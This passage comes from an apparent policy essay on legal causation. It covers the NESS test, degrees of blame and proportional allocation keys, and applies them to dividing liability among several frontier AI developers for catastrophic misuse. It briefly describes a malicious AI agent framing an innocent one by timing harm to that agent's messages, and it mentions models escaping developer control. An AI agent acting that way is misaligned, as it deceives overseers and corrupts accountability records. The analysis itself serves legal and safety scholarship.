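"Material" and "substantial" don't tell a judge how to recognise a cause that made no difference. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré suggested a way in *Causation in the Law* (1959), and Richard Wright developed it in "Causation in Tort Law" (1985). Wright called it the *NESS test*, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Wright gave no mathematical version, but Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, offers one. An event A is a cause of a harm if there is a set of events that

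- all actually happened,
- include A,
- are together sufficient for the harm, and
- are not sufficient without A.

The NESS test differs from the but-for question in that we remove A from a chosen set of the conditions that were present, rather than from everything that happened. For the merged fires, one such set contains the railway's fire, the wind, the dry ground and the house. Together, these were enough for the house to burn down. Without the railway's fire, nothing left in the set would have burned it, so that fire was a cause. The other fire also happened, but the set can leave it out. If we replace the railway's fire with the other fire, the same reasoning shows that the other fire was a cause too.

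The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers whose summaries of the law many US judges follow, reached a similar position in its Restatement (Third) of Torts. Section 26 keeps the but-for question as the normal rule. Section 27 adds that if each of several acts would have caused the harm by itself at the same time, each counts as a factual cause. That wording covers the two fires but not cases in which no single act was enough. The official commentary extends the rule to those cases. In its example, three people carelessly lean on a car parked at the edge of a mountain, and the car goes over. Pushing it over took the force of at least two of them, and any two would have been enough, so the commentary treats all three as causes of the car's destruction.

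### Five employers and five developers

Williams and colleagues imagine a worker who spends his career at five asbestos mines, none of which protects him. Exposure at any two mines is enough to cause the cancer mesothelioma, which he develops.

1. Remove the first mine's asbestos and leave everything else as it was. The worker still has four exposures and needs only two to fall ill. The first mine is therefore not a but-for cause.
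2. Now choose a smaller set of things that happened, the exposures at the first and second mines. Two exposures are sufficient.
3. Remove the first mine from this set. The worker has only one exposure left, which is not sufficient. The first mine was a necessary element of a sufficient set, so it is a NESS cause.

The same reasoning applies to each mine, so none of the five is a but-for cause and all five are NESS causes. A suitable set contains exactly two mines. In a set of three, no mine is necessary, because removing one leaves two exposures, which are still enough. The test requires only one suitable set, and each mine belongs to four.

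Williams and colleagues say that courts in some jurisdictions would hold all of these employers liable, and they consider this a real risk for AI companies. They suggest it could also arise when several models contribute to harming one person, for example through sexual images made without consent. They don't attempt a full legal analysis, and actual asbestos cases are harder because doctors can rarely tell how many exposures were needed to cause the disease or which ones mattered.

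Suppose an attacker needs 1,000 AI agents to shut down a hospital network and runs 500 on each of five developers' models. Each developer can prove that the attack would have succeeded without its own 500 agents. But any two developers supplied enough agents, so all five are NESS causes. The choice of test would also change a safety framework like Meta's, which treats a model as critical only if the catastrophe would not occur without it. None of these five models would be critical under that definition, but all five would be if Meta used the NESS test.

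All five developers are NESS causes only because the attacker used all five. Suppose he had run 500 agents at each of two developers and kept accounts at the other three in reserve. The two he used would be NESS causes but still not but-for causes, because he could have replaced either of them. The other three would be neither, because they contributed nothing to the attack. They may have been just as careless, and a regulator could reasonably want to penalise them, but it would have to do so for the danger they created rather than for this attack.

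### Covid-19 and a heroin overdose

A prominent recent legal dispute over causes that were each unnecessary arose from the pandemic. In March 2020 the British government closed many businesses in response to Covid-19 cases across the country. Some owners were insured against interruptions following any case of certain infectious diseases within 25 miles of their premises. The insurers argued that the government would have imposed the same restrictions even without the cases near any one business, so those cases had not caused its losses.

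The UK Supreme Court rejected this argument in *FCA v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd* (2021). The judges borrowed an example from the legal scholar Jane Stapleton, in which twenty people push a bus over a cliff when about thirteen would have been enough. No single push was necessary or sufficient, but it seems right to call each one a cause. The judges likewise treated every case of Covid-19 as a separate and equally effective cause of the restrictions.

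As a fallback, the insurers argued for weighing the local cases against all the cases elsewhere, which would make the local ones look negligible wherever the business was. The judges objected that the policies gave no indication of what proportion would be enough. They also pointed out that an owner's cover would depend on how many people fell ill outside the circle, even if the number inside it and the restrictions stayed the same. The loss could not be divided between groups of cases, so the question of whether an insured event had caused it was "an all or nothing one". A developer that calls its own contribution small beside its rivals' makes much the same argument as the insurers.

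The judges were interpreting a contract, however, and said fault was irrelevant to it. They thought businesses buying this insurance would have expected an outbreak to spread beyond 25 miles, so it made little commercial sense for the wider outbreak to cancel their cover. AI developers, unlike the insurers, have not sold cover against the harm in question. The decision is good evidence that senior judges will accept a cause that was neither necessary nor sufficient, but weaker evidence of how they would decide a negligence claim.

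The Supreme Court reached the opposite conclusion in *Burrage*. Joshua Banka died in April 2010 after a long binge in which he took heroin, oxycodone and other drugs. Marcus Burrage had sold him the heroin. Under federal law, a dealer faces at least 20 years in prison if death "results from" the use of the drug. Two medical experts testified that the heroin had contributed to Banka's death, but neither could say that he would have lived without it. The trial judge told the jury that a contributing cause was enough, and the jury convicted Burrage.

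The US Supreme Court unanimously reversed that conviction, though Burrage remained guilty of selling the heroin. Scalia wrote that Congress could have chosen the words "contributes to" but did not. The government had argued that a drug should count if it was part of a combination that was itself a but-for cause of death. Scalia mentioned a leading torts textbook that suggests almost the same rule for cases where the but-for test would excuse everyone. Under that rule, all five mines would be causes, but the textbook conceded in 1984 that no judicial opinion had approved it.

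The decision's reach is limited because it concerned a criminal statute with a severe penalty, and American courts read ambiguous criminal statutes in the defendant's favour. Scalia also left open whether the traditional exception is right when two causes are each enough by themselves, like the two fires, because nobody had shown that the heroin alone would have killed Banka.

Scalia's worry about probabilities matters more for AI. One expert had testified that Banka's death would have been "very less likely" without the heroin. Scalia asked whether it would be enough for a drug to make death 50 per cent more likely, or 15, or 5, and answered, "Who knows." The same difficulty arises when a court uses a developer's marginal risk to decide what caused a disaster. Suppose a model raised the risk of an attack from 2 per cent to 10 per cent, and the attack then happened. If the model never prevents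 an attack, about four in five such attacks would not have happened without it. On that evidence, a civil court might call the model a but-for cause, because it needs only to find causation more likely than not, but a criminal court that needs proof beyond reasonable doubt should not. So a developer could have a large but-for marginal before the attack even though a court could not later convict it as a but-for cause.

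### What makes a set sufficient

Halpern's main complaint about the NESS test is that nobody has defined "sufficient". In his variation on a case that Wright had discussed, Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots Pamela dead before the poison can work. David should be the only cause. But the poisoned tea and Pamela's drinking it look sufficient for her death, and they would not be sufficient without the poison, so the test seems to make Claire a cause as well.

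Wright replies that the poison could be a cause only if Pamela was alive when it took effect. Halpern agrees that this fact is crucial, but does not see how it helps. In his view, the poison and the drinking are sufficient for her death without that fact, since she dies whether or not she lives long enough for the poison to work. He also thinks that Wright's way of adding conditions has no obvious end, since the set might also have to include the facts that Pamela was not immune and that nobody gave her an antidote.

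Wright later wrote that a cause must belong to the complete set of conditions in "the relevant causal law". This seems to answer the poison case, because the law by which poison kills includes the poison acting on a living body, and that never happened. Halpern objects that Wright defines neither a causal law nor when one is relevant. Wright's answer matches what almost everyone thinks about Pamela, but only because people already know how poison works. Halpern's objection matters when the process is less familiar, because people could then disagree about what the law contains and the test wouldn't settle it.

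For AI misuse, the missing details are mostly about what the attacker did. If a terrorist asked two chatbots for instructions but built the weapon entirely from the second one's answer, the first is like Claire's poison. Halpern points out that lawyers deal with preemption by looking for evidence that would differ between the two possible accounts, such as the side on which a bullet entered. For chatbots, that evidence might be chat logs, or an error in the weapon that appears in only one chatbot's instructions. Without such evidence, a court could know exactly how dangerous each model was and still be unable to identify the cause.

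Another difficulty is whether a set can include things that people failed to do. In one of Halpern's examples, a doctor forgets to treat a patient, Billy, who stays ill. If the doctor's omission is a cause, then apparently so are the omissions of the hospital's 99 other doctors, any of whom could have treated him. Halpern's remedy is to add a theory of what is normal. Doctors normally treat their own patients and not other doctors', so only Billy's doctor departed from the norm. A missing safeguard is also an omission. A court would need a standard for what developers normally do or ought to do before it could call the missing safeguard a cause without also blaming every cloud provider and official who might have stopped the attack. If the court took that standard from current industry practice, a general decline in safeguards would make each company's lack of them look normal.

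Whether a smaller contribution is a cause under the NESS test can depend on whether the larger one may be divided. In an example from Wright, one factory discharges 15 units of effluent and another discharges 13, when 14 are enough to cause injury. The larger discharge is a but-for cause, but the smaller is not. The smaller isn't a NESS cause either if the sufficient set must include all 15 of the first factory's units. If the set can include just four of them, the smaller discharge is a NESS cause, because four units plus 13 are enough to cause injury and four alone are not. Halpern thinks the answer should depend on whether the first factory could have discharged four units or could only switch its discharge on and off.

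This makes one factory's status depend on another factory's controls. Dyrkolbotn questions the same kind of dependence in a case where Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison and Julie gives him a full one. Under the NESS test, Jane is normally not a cause of Bob's death, but she would be if Julie's only alternative had been to give half a dose herself. Dyrkolbotn sees no reason why Jane's part in the death should depend on something Julie could have done but didn't.

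If one may always divide the larger contribution, the test has the opposite problem and counts almost everyone as a cause. Suppose a large developer's model runs 1,500 of the attacker's agents, a small developer's runs ten, and 1,000 are enough. A set containing 995 of the large developer's agents and the small developer's ten is sufficient, but it would not be without the ten. The small developer therefore counts as a cause, even though the attack had 510 more agents than it needed.

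Wright accepts results like this. He argues that someone who adds a teaspoon of water to a flood has contributed to it, because a flood made up entirely of a million people's teaspoons would otherwise have no cause. He treats liability as a separate, moral question, and thinks courts generally should not impose it when the contribution was trivial and unnecessary. Section 36 of the Restatement likewise excludes trivial contributions from liability without denying that they were causes. The UK Supreme Court disagreed with Wright about the theory. Its judges thought that whether one of very many events is a cause at all depends on why somebody is asking. The two views might produce the same result for a developer in court, but under Wright's view the developer would have to argue openly that its contribution was too small to matter, instead of saying that it made none.

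Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, supply some of the precision that Halpern wants. They designed a system to identify which AI agents or robots are responsible for an accident. Each agent signs its messages and cites the earlier messages that it acted on. After an accident, the system first discards any command whose intended effect never reached the outcome, which would rule out Claire's poison as a cause. It then tests the remaining commands with a formal definition of causation that Halpern developed from his work with the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

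Du and Chen prove that their method picks out the same causes as the NESS test in *monotone* cases, where adding another contributing event never prevents the harm. The asbestos case is monotone because no exposure makes the worker healthier. Cases involving several AI developers often fall outside the proof, because a second company's model can serve as a backup and a careful company can draw users away from a careless one, so removing either might increase the harm. The method also assumes that agents influence one another only through the recorded messages, and rival companies keep no shared record of that kind.

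Du and Chen also found that a malicious agent can frame an innocent one by adopting the rule "do harm whenever that agent sends a message", which makes the innocent agent's message a but-for cause of the harm. They therefore call an agent culpable only if it also broke a duty. AI companies could create a similar situation without malice. If one company weakened its safeguards whenever a rival released a new model, the rival's release could become a but-for cause of the resulting harm, however careful the rival had been.

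### Degrees of responsibility

The NESS test answers yes or no. The five mines are all causes, as they would be if all five exposures had been necessary, and the test doesn't distinguish between these cases. Nor does it help a court divide the damages. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a number that at least measures how close each party was to being decisive. Let k be the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that party. Its *degree of responsibility* is

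1/(k + 1).

A party that is not a cause has a degree of responsibility of 0. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each of the six votes for the winner was decisive, so each of those voters has a degree of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6.

For the first mine to be decisive, the worker must have exactly one other exposure. He actually has four others, so three would have to go. With k = 3, the first mine's degree is 1/4, as is every other mine's. The five degrees sum to 1.25. The sum changes with the number of exposures needed, although the number of mines and the harm stay the same:

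| Exposures needed | Degree for each of five mines | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/5 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1.67 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 |

Only in the top row do the degrees sum to one and so properly divide the harm. In the case of the twenty people and the bus, each person has a degree of 1/8, and the sum is again 2.5. Du and Chen use a version of the same measure and warn that its results need not sum to one.

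Degrees of responsibility can also sum to less than one. In Chockler and Halpern's example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's hits first. Billy's throw is not a cause, so his degree is zero. Suzy's is 1/2, because the outcome would have depended on her throw if Billy had not thrown. A terrorist's choice between two interchangeable chatbots has the same structure, so on this measure the maker of the one he used would get 1/2 and the other maker would get zero.

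One advantage of the measure over the but-for marginal is that additional careless rivals never reduce a contributor's number to zero, but they still reduce it. If a sixth mine had exposed the worker, each mine's degree would have fallen from 1/4 to 1/5, though none of the first five had become safer. Anyone who wanted the measure to discourage carelessness would have to explain why a developer should benefit when its rivals behave worse.

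Halpern calls the definition naive. It can also ignore the size of each person's contribution. If one person controls 1,000 votes and can split them, and another controls a single vote for the same side, the single vote still has a degree of 1/2, because it would be decisive if the other person split theirs 500–500. Halpern considers giving people different weights, or counting how many different sets of changes would make someone decisive instead of considering only the smallest number of changes needed. Experiments on how people assign responsibility give some support to both the original definition and the counting approach. They show how people tend to judge, but not how a court or regulator should.

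### Harm that has not happened

A risk report is written before any catastrophe, so there are no actual events from which to choose a sufficient set. To use the NESS test, an evaluator has to imagine the ways a catastrophe could happen, give each a probability, and apply the test within each one. A developer's chance of being a NESS cause is the sum of the probabilities of the imagined catastrophes in which it is a cause.

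A developer's chance of being a NESS cause can differ greatly from its but-for marginal. In the earlier example with 100 equally likely futures, the but-for marginals of A, B and C are 0, 0 and 3 percentage points. If every model that would be enough for a catastrophe in a given future plays a part in it, their chances of being a NESS cause are 10%, 10% and 4%. If attackers always turned to A's model first and never used B's, B's chance would fall to zero, although the risk from every combination of developers would not change.

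The difference is most useful when a catastrophe requires several developers and one more contributes than necessary. Suppose any two of three developers are enough for a catastrophe, and there is a 10 per cent chance that all three contribute to one. Each developer's but-for marginal risk and stand-alone risk are both zero, but each has a 10 per cent chance of being a NESS cause. These chances sum to 30 percentage points, so they estimate the total no better, but each developer would at least have to report that it might help cause a catastrophe.

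Degrees of responsibility can be extended to future events in the same way. Chockler and Halpern call the probability-weighted average degree of responsibility the *degree of blame*. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one of them, nobody knows which, has a live bullet. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. For A, B and C, the blame is 4.83, 4.83 and 3.33 points, which add up to the total risk of 13 points only because each model that contributes is enough by itself. When any two of the three models are enough, each developer's blame is 5 points and the sum is 15, which is 1.5 times the total risk in that case.

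Blame also depends on whose beliefs are used to set the probabilities. Halpern describes a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor has no blame for a patient's death if judged by his own beliefs, but a lot if judged by the beliefs he would have had after reading the literature and taking the patient's blood pressure. A developer that never tested its model for dangerous abilities could honestly believe that the model would not contribute to any harm, so an evaluator should use the beliefs that competent testing would have produced.

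### The wording of the new AI laws

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. It defines this risk in terms of contribution, as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's activities with a frontier model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. These include a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

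Scalia had said that Congress could have written "contributes to" if it wanted a test broader than but-for, and California's legislators wrote something similar. On a natural reading, a developer has to consider the chance that its model will be one of the causes of a disaster, not how much the model raises the chance of the disaster, so a but-for marginal of zero would not show that the catastrophic risk is zero. The law doesn't define how large a contribution must be to be "material", so developers could disagree about small contributions as much as Wright and the British judges did. The definition determines what companies must assess and disclose, not who must pay after a catastrophe, so a negligence claim would still depend on the ordinary rules of causation.

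New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with slightly different wording. It covered critical harms that a developer's model had "caused or materially enabled". If another person inflicted the harm, the developer's activities also had to be a "substantial factor" in it, which is close to what the Minnesota judges required of the fire that burned Anderson's property. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments to bring it closer to California's law, so the California wording may matter more in both states.

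SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risk from information that a model gives out if the public can already get it in substantially similar form from "a source other than a foundation model". Foundation model is the law's term for a broad class of general-purpose AI models. A developer can therefore point to a textbook or a website, but not to a rival's chatbot. The exclusion resembles a marginal risk clause whose baseline is closer to a world without modern AI than to one in which competitors already operate.

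The boundary could become hard to draw. If someone posts a rival chatbot's answer on a public website, the developer could argue that the website is now the source. The exclusion covers only information, so a developer whose model carries out a cyberattack by itself cannot use it, even if instructions for the same attack are publicly available.

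## Proportional rules for dividing a shared harm

A court that finds five companies to be causes of the same harm still has to decide how much each of them should pay. A regulator that wants to charge companies for risk before any harm occurs has a similar problem. Both often solve it with a *proportional rule*. They choose some measurable quantity, the *key*, and give each party the same share of the harm as it has of the key:

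a party's share = total harm × (its amount of the key / everyone's amount of the key).

If a harm costs £1 million and is divided in proportion to sales, a company with 30 per cent of sales pays £300,000. Proportional shares always add up to the total, while but-for marginal estimates generally don't. But the total has to be known first, and the shares would add up even if they were based on something irrelevant, such as the length of each company's name.

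A proportional rule also differs from how courts have traditionally treated people who together cause a single harm. Suppose Ann and Ben's dog causes a car crash that costs the driver £10,000, and a court finds Ann and Ben equally at fault. Under *proportional liability*, which lawyers also call several liability, the driver can claim £5,000 from each. Under *joint and several liability*, the driver can claim the full £10,000 from Ann, who then has to recover half of it from Ben. If Ben is bankrupt, the driver loses £5,000 under proportional liability, and Ann loses it under joint and several liability. Both rules require a key for dividing the loss, because under joint and several liability Ann and Ben still have to work out what they owe each other.

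### How courts have chosen a key

American drug companies once sold DES, a synthetic hormone, to pregnant women to prevent miscarriages. It could cause cancer in their daughters ten or more years later. About 200 companies made it to an identical formula, and when Judith Sindell developed a tumour, nobody could find out which company had made the DES her mother took. California's highest court had already ruled on a similar problem. Two hunters had carelessly fired towards a third man, who could not prove whose shot injured his eye, and the court held both liable for the whole injury. But that man had sued both hunters, whereas the company that harmed Sindell might not have been among the few she sued.

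In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California divided damages by market share instead. If Sindell sued companies that together had sold a substantial share of the drug DES, each would owe a share of her damages equal to its share of the market, unless it could prove that it had not made the DES her mother took. One company had already been dismissed from the case after showing that it began making DES only after Sindell was born.

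Three of the seven judges dissented. Justice Frank Richardson objected that a company could have to pay even though it very probably had nothing to do with Sindell's illness. That is true of her case taken alone, but over many cases each company pays for roughly the harm it caused. If a company sold 20 per cent of the DES and the drug injured 1,000 women, the company probably injured about 200 of them. Paying 20 per cent of the damages in all 1,000 cases would cost it about as much as paying those 200 women in full.

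This argument assumes that the product is equally dangerous whoever makes it, which isn't true of AI models. It also assumes that there are many victims with separate injuries. After a single AI catastrophe, a developer with 20 per cent of the market either contributed or didn't, and no later cases would correct the error of holding it liable for 20 per cent of the harm. Charging developers for risk in advance avoids this second problem, because the charge is meant to reflect expected harm, but it doesn't account for some models being more dangerous than others.

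From 2002, a British worker with mesothelioma could sue any employer that had negligently exposed him to asbestos, even if he could not prove whose asbestos had caused the cancer. In *Barker v Corus (UK) Ltd* (2006), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that each such employer owed only a share of the damages, in proportion to the risk it had created. Lord Hoffmann thought the length of exposure might be the most practical measure of that risk, with allowances for its intensity and the type of asbestos. He reasoned that someone who has caused a harm shouldn't pay less because others caused it too, but that these employers only might have caused the cancer.

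Hoffmann called chances "infinitely divisible" and compared the employers to people with different numbers of raffle tickets. Only one ticket wins a given prize, so the holders' chances don't overlap and can be added. Adding chances is a reasonable approximation for mesothelioma, because the judges understood that a single exposure probably causes it and that each exposure adds a fairly small risk. It would be a poor approximation for the interchangeable developers A and B, whose chances overlap as if they held copies of the same ticket.

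The decision mattered most to victims whose former employers had gone out of business. In one of the three cases before the judges, four companies had exposed a Mr Patterson to asbestos. Two of the companies, which accounted for 83 per cent of the time he was exposed, were insolvent, and so were their insurers. If his damages were £100,000, his family could collect only about £17,000 under the judges' rule.

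Less than three months later, Parliament reversed the decision for mesothelioma. The *Compensation Act 2006* makes each responsible employer liable for the whole of the damage, and applies as if it had always been the law. An employer that pays can then claim contributions from the others, normally according to how long each exposed the worker. Parliament therefore kept the judges' method of division, but used it to divide the cost among employers instead of to limit what the victim receives. The Act covers only mesothelioma. In 2016, the Court of Appeal let a claimant sue over lung cancer caused by asbestos, but each employer owed only its own portion, as the At Work Partnership reports, and the claimant recovered only part of the damages.

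An allocation key based on time is of little use when thousands of people contribute to a harm in different ways. Doyle Paroline pleaded guilty in 2009 to possessing images of child sexual abuse, two of which showed a victim whom the courts call Amy. Thousands of other people had images of her. She sought about $3.4 million from him for therapy and lost income resulting from the trade in the images. Nobody could show that her losses would have been smaller without him. Amy argued that he still owed the full amount because he was part of a group whose conduct together was sufficient to cause her losses.

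In *Paroline v. United States*, the US Supreme Court (2014) rejected that conclusion but held that Paroline still had to pay something. It accepted that he was part of the cause, though not a but-for cause of any identifiable loss. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that the amount should match "the defendant's relative role in the causal process" (quoted in Courthouse News). Courts could consider how many other offenders there were and whether the defendant had distributed the images, but Kennedy gave them no formula. Chief Justice John Roberts dissented, arguing that any figure a court chose would be arbitrary.

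If 10,000 people shared Amy's $3.4 million in losses equally, each would owe $340. Congress evidently thought such amounts too small. The *Amy, Vicky, and Andy Child Pornography Victim Assistance Act of 2018* keeps the phrase "relative role" but sets a minimum payment of $3,000, and it ends every offender's liability once the victim has recovered her losses in full. If each paid the minimum, 1,134 offenders would cover Amy's losses.

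Kennedy's main objection to making Paroline pay the full amount was that he would be paying on behalf of thousands of strangers, with no practical way to recover the money from them. This objection would be much weaker coming from frontier AI developers, because there are only a few of them, they know who their rivals are, and they can afford lawyers.

### Bank scores and shares of warming

Bank regulators use proportional shares before any harm has happened. The failure of a very large bank can damage the whole financial system, so such banks must hold extra capital. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards, scores them on five equally weighted categories: size, links with other financial institutions, how hard their services would be to replace, complexity, and activity across borders. A bank's score in each category is essentially its share of the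 total for a large sample of banks. A bank with 3 per cent of the total in every category scores 300 basis points (hundredths of a per cent) and must hold extra capital equal to 1.5 per cent of its risk-weighted assets.

Because these scores are shares, they measure how a bank compares with its peers, not how dangerous banking is. If every bank doubled in size and complexity, every score and percentage surcharge would stay the same. When the US Federal Reserve adopted its own rules in 2015, it added a second method that divides by fixed amounts instead of current totals, so growth by all the banks raises all their scores. A regulator that charged AI developers by their shares of some allocation key would likewise need a separate estimate of total risk, because developers could otherwise all become more dangerous together without paying more.

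Climate scientists have divided responsibility for warming among countries since 1997, when Brazil proposed that industrialised countries cut emissions according to how much each had warmed the planet. The simplest method assigns each country a share of warming equal to its share of past emissions. Matthew Jones and colleagues used roughly this method for three greenhouse gases in a 2023 study and attributed 17.3 per cent of the warming between 1850 and 2021 to the United States and 12.3 per cent to China. A later starting date would lower the American share and raise the Chinese one, so countries could still dispute their shares even if the measurements were exact.

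The more carbon dioxide there is in the air, the less extra heat another tonne traps. This makes countries substitutes, because each adds less heat when the other also emits. Suppose two countries with equal emissions together double the concentration. They trap about 3.7 watts of extra heat per square metre, whereas one alone would have trapped 2.2. Each country's but-for marginal is therefore about 1.5, and the two unrounded marginals add up to about 3.1, less than the 3.7 the countries trap together.

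The *normalised marginal* method considers a small cut in each country's emissions instead of removing them all. Scientists calculate how much less warming there would be if a country had emitted, say, 1 per cent less, and multiply this by 100. They then scale every country's figure by the same factor so that the figures add up to the actual warming. The two countries in the example get half each. With several gases, a country's share of the warming can differ from its share of emissions, because the gases affect the climate in different ways.

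The method works for warming because nearly every tonne makes some difference. It would fail for A and B because, if A had been absent on only 1 per cent of days, B's model would still have been present on those days, leaving the risk unchanged. A's normalised marginal is therefore zero, however small the reduction.

### Four keys for three developers

In the running example, A and B each create a risk of 10 percentage points alone and C creates 4, but the total is only 13. If we also suppose that A has 60 per cent of all users, B 10 per cent and C 30 per cent, four possible keys divide the 13 points as follows:

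| Key | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4.33 | 4.33 | 4.33 |
| Stand-alone risk | 5.42 | 5.42 | 2.17 |
| But-for marginal | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Users | 7.8 | 1.3 | 3.9 |

Equal shares require no measurement, but they ignore how much risk each company creates. C's share is 4.33 points, more than the risk it would create by itself. If a fourth company with a harmless model joined the industry, its share would be 3.25 points, and the other companies' shares would fall.

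Using but-for marginals as the key is worse. The marginals are 0, 0 and 3. Scaling them up to the total makes the sum correct but leaves the individual shares wrong, because C is assigned all 13 points, including the ten that would remain without it. It also gives A a strong reason to want B to stay open. If B closed, the total would still be 13, but A's marginal would rise from zero to 9 and its share from zero to 9.75 points.

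Stand-alone risk is a much better key. It treats A and B alike, assigns C a smaller share, and gives A a reason to improve even when B hasn't. Suppose A adds safeguards that halve its stand-alone risk to 5 points. The total stays at 13 because B is as dangerous as before, so A's but-for marginal remains zero. But A's share falls from 5.42 points to 3.42. If B then adds safeguards for the same reason, the total falls too.

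The key still has some odd effects. It assigns A and B a total of 10.83 points, although they would create a risk of only 10 if C didn't exist. It assigns C 2.17, although C adds 3. C overlaps little with the others, but its share is reduced mainly because A and B overlap with each other. If A and B merged, their combined stand-alone risk would be 10, so their share would drop to 9.29 points and C's would rise to 3.71, even though no model had changed.

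Both risk-based keys also fail when any two of three developers are enough to cause a catastrophe, because every stand-alone risk and every but-for marginal risk is then zero. The rule would require dividing zero by zero, so a court or regulator would have to use another key.

Dividing the harm by number of users assigns A six times B's share, even though their models are equally dangerous. This could be right if attackers choose models in proportion to their popularity. But the risks in the running example contain no information about popularity, so anyone who uses this rule has to justify that assumption separately.

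### Compute, revenue and usage as keys

A developer's stand-alone risk does not appear in its accounts, so a working rule would probably use something easier to measure. Developers would then have a reason to reduce whatever the rule measured, whether or not this made anyone safer.

Computing power, or *compute*, is a reasonable proxy for a model's abilities, and the chips and electricity are hard to hide. Using compute as the key for dividing harm, however, favours developers that need little of it to produce dangerous abilities. A company can train a small model on a larger one's answers, or start from a model that someone else has released, and so report little compute. If the key counted all of a company's compute, running safety tests would also increase its share of the harm. A regulator could exempt those tests, but companies would then label as much of their work as they could "safety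 research".

Auditors already check revenue, and a company that has it can usually pay its share. But dividing harm by revenue rewards giving models away. A developer that lets anyone download its most capable model for free might owe almost nothing, even if attackers prefer that model because nobody can withdraw it or monitor its use. A company that includes AI in a search engine or an office package also has some choice over how much of the price counts as AI revenue.

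Usage is a good basis for dividing the harm from accidents that affect individual users, such as bad medical advice, because more users generally mean more accidents. It is much less suitable for misuse, where one customer can cause the catastrophe. It may be useless for loss of control, because a developer could run its most dangerous model only inside the company and be assigned no share of the risk from it. Nobody can reliably count the users of downloaded models. The choice of unit also matters, since an app with millions of occasional users may do less work than a system with a thousand customers who run agents all day.

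Banks have already engaged in this sort of gaming. Supervisors measured several parts of the surcharge score at the end of the year, and researchers at the European Central Bank found that large banks cut back some of the relevant activities just before that date. In March 2024 the Basel Committee proposed using averages over the year instead. AI developers could similarly delay a release or a training run until after the measurement date.

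Combining several indicators, as the bank score does, makes any one of them less worth manipulating, but someone has to choose the weights. The Basel Committee's equal weights are easy to explain, but they would match each category's actual contribution to a financial crisis only by coincidence. Bank supervisors can at least compare their scores with past crises, while an AI regulator would have no past catastrophes to use for comparison.

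### Shared residual liability

*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) describes who owes what share as an unresolved gap in AI liability. Hilbert focuses mostly on companies that contribute to the same system, such as one that trains a model and another that puts it into an app, and suggests that each should pay according to how much its decisions shaped the harmful output. Where this is hard to prove, he points to existing schemes that avoid tracing each harm to its source. The United States taxes every vaccine dose to compensate people for injuries, which in effect divides the cost by usage. About 60 per cent of the compensation fund's awards are paid through settlements in which the government makes no finding that a vaccine caused the injury. Nuclear operators must contribute to a common insurance pool.

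In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025), Ben Gil Friedman, a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, proposes a pooling scheme for rival AI developers. He starts from the fact that no company could pay for a large enough catastrophe, citing an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Once damages exceed everything a company owns, a larger disaster costs it no more, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it little reason to prevent one.

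Under Friedman's scheme, the company that caused the catastrophe would pay what it could, and all the other frontier developers would have to cover the rest in proportion to their riskiness. He modeled it on the state guaranty associations through which American insurers cover the debts of insurers that fail. Suppose A causes $1 trillion of damage and can pay only $300 billion. If riskiness is measured by stand-alone risk, B and C would split the remaining $700 billion in the ratio 10 to 4, so B would pay $500 billion and C $200 billion, assuming they had that much.

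The main purpose is to make rivals watch each other. If A has a 1 per cent chance of causing this catastrophe, A's existence costs B an expected $5 billion, and halving A's risk would be worth $2.5 billion to B. Friedman expects companies to respond by agreeing on safety practices, paying for outside audits, and sharing tools that detect or prevent dangerous behaviour in AI systems. They may have little reason to develop such tools for others now, because rivals could copy them for free. He suggests an exemption from competition law to allow the agreements. The companies might also insure each other and charge careless members more, much as many large American law firms share the cost of professional claims.

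Friedman's scheme would considerably weaken the marginal risk argument. A company whose rivals are equally dangerous might truthfully report that it adds nothing to total risk, but it would still have to pay when one of those rivals caused a disaster.

Friedman considers the objection that companies would become more careless if others had to pay for their mistakes. He answers that the others would pay only after the responsible company had run out of money, so that company would lose as much as it does now. He admits that bankrupting a company could backfire, for instance if it was close to a safety breakthrough or if less scrupulous rivals would buy its technology. In such cases, the scheme could start at a lower threshold, with the others' payments treated as loans. He also argues that if some carelessness remained, its cost would at least move from the public to companies that can do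 something about it.

Riskiness is harder to measure. Friedman suggests a formula based on inputs such as compute, parameter count and AI revenue, similar to the formulas that set US banks' payments for deposit insurance. Better safeguards would not change any of those three inputs, although Friedman says a company could reduce its obligations by becoming safer. A company could lower its score only by reducing them, unless the formula also measured safeguards, which outsiders find hard to assess. Friedman also warns that a safety rule based on parameter counts could soon miss dangerous models, because new designs may reach the same abilities at a smaller size.

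Friedman's scheme also takes effect only after a court has found some company liable, and he accepts that it would achieve little if courts rarely did so. If several companies' models contributed to a catastrophe and none was necessary, a judge who insisted on the but-for test might find nobody liable, leaving no unpaid damages for other companies to share. Even if a court did hold someone liable, the entire industry might be unable to pay $16 trillion.

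### Mock jurors and the case for joint liability

American juries often divide fault by assigning percentages based on their own judgement. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, a study from November, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how people do this when an AI system is involved. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four invented cases, in which a chatbot or AI agent played a part in a fake kidnapping, a harmful diet, a leaked manuscript or the loss of a company's data.

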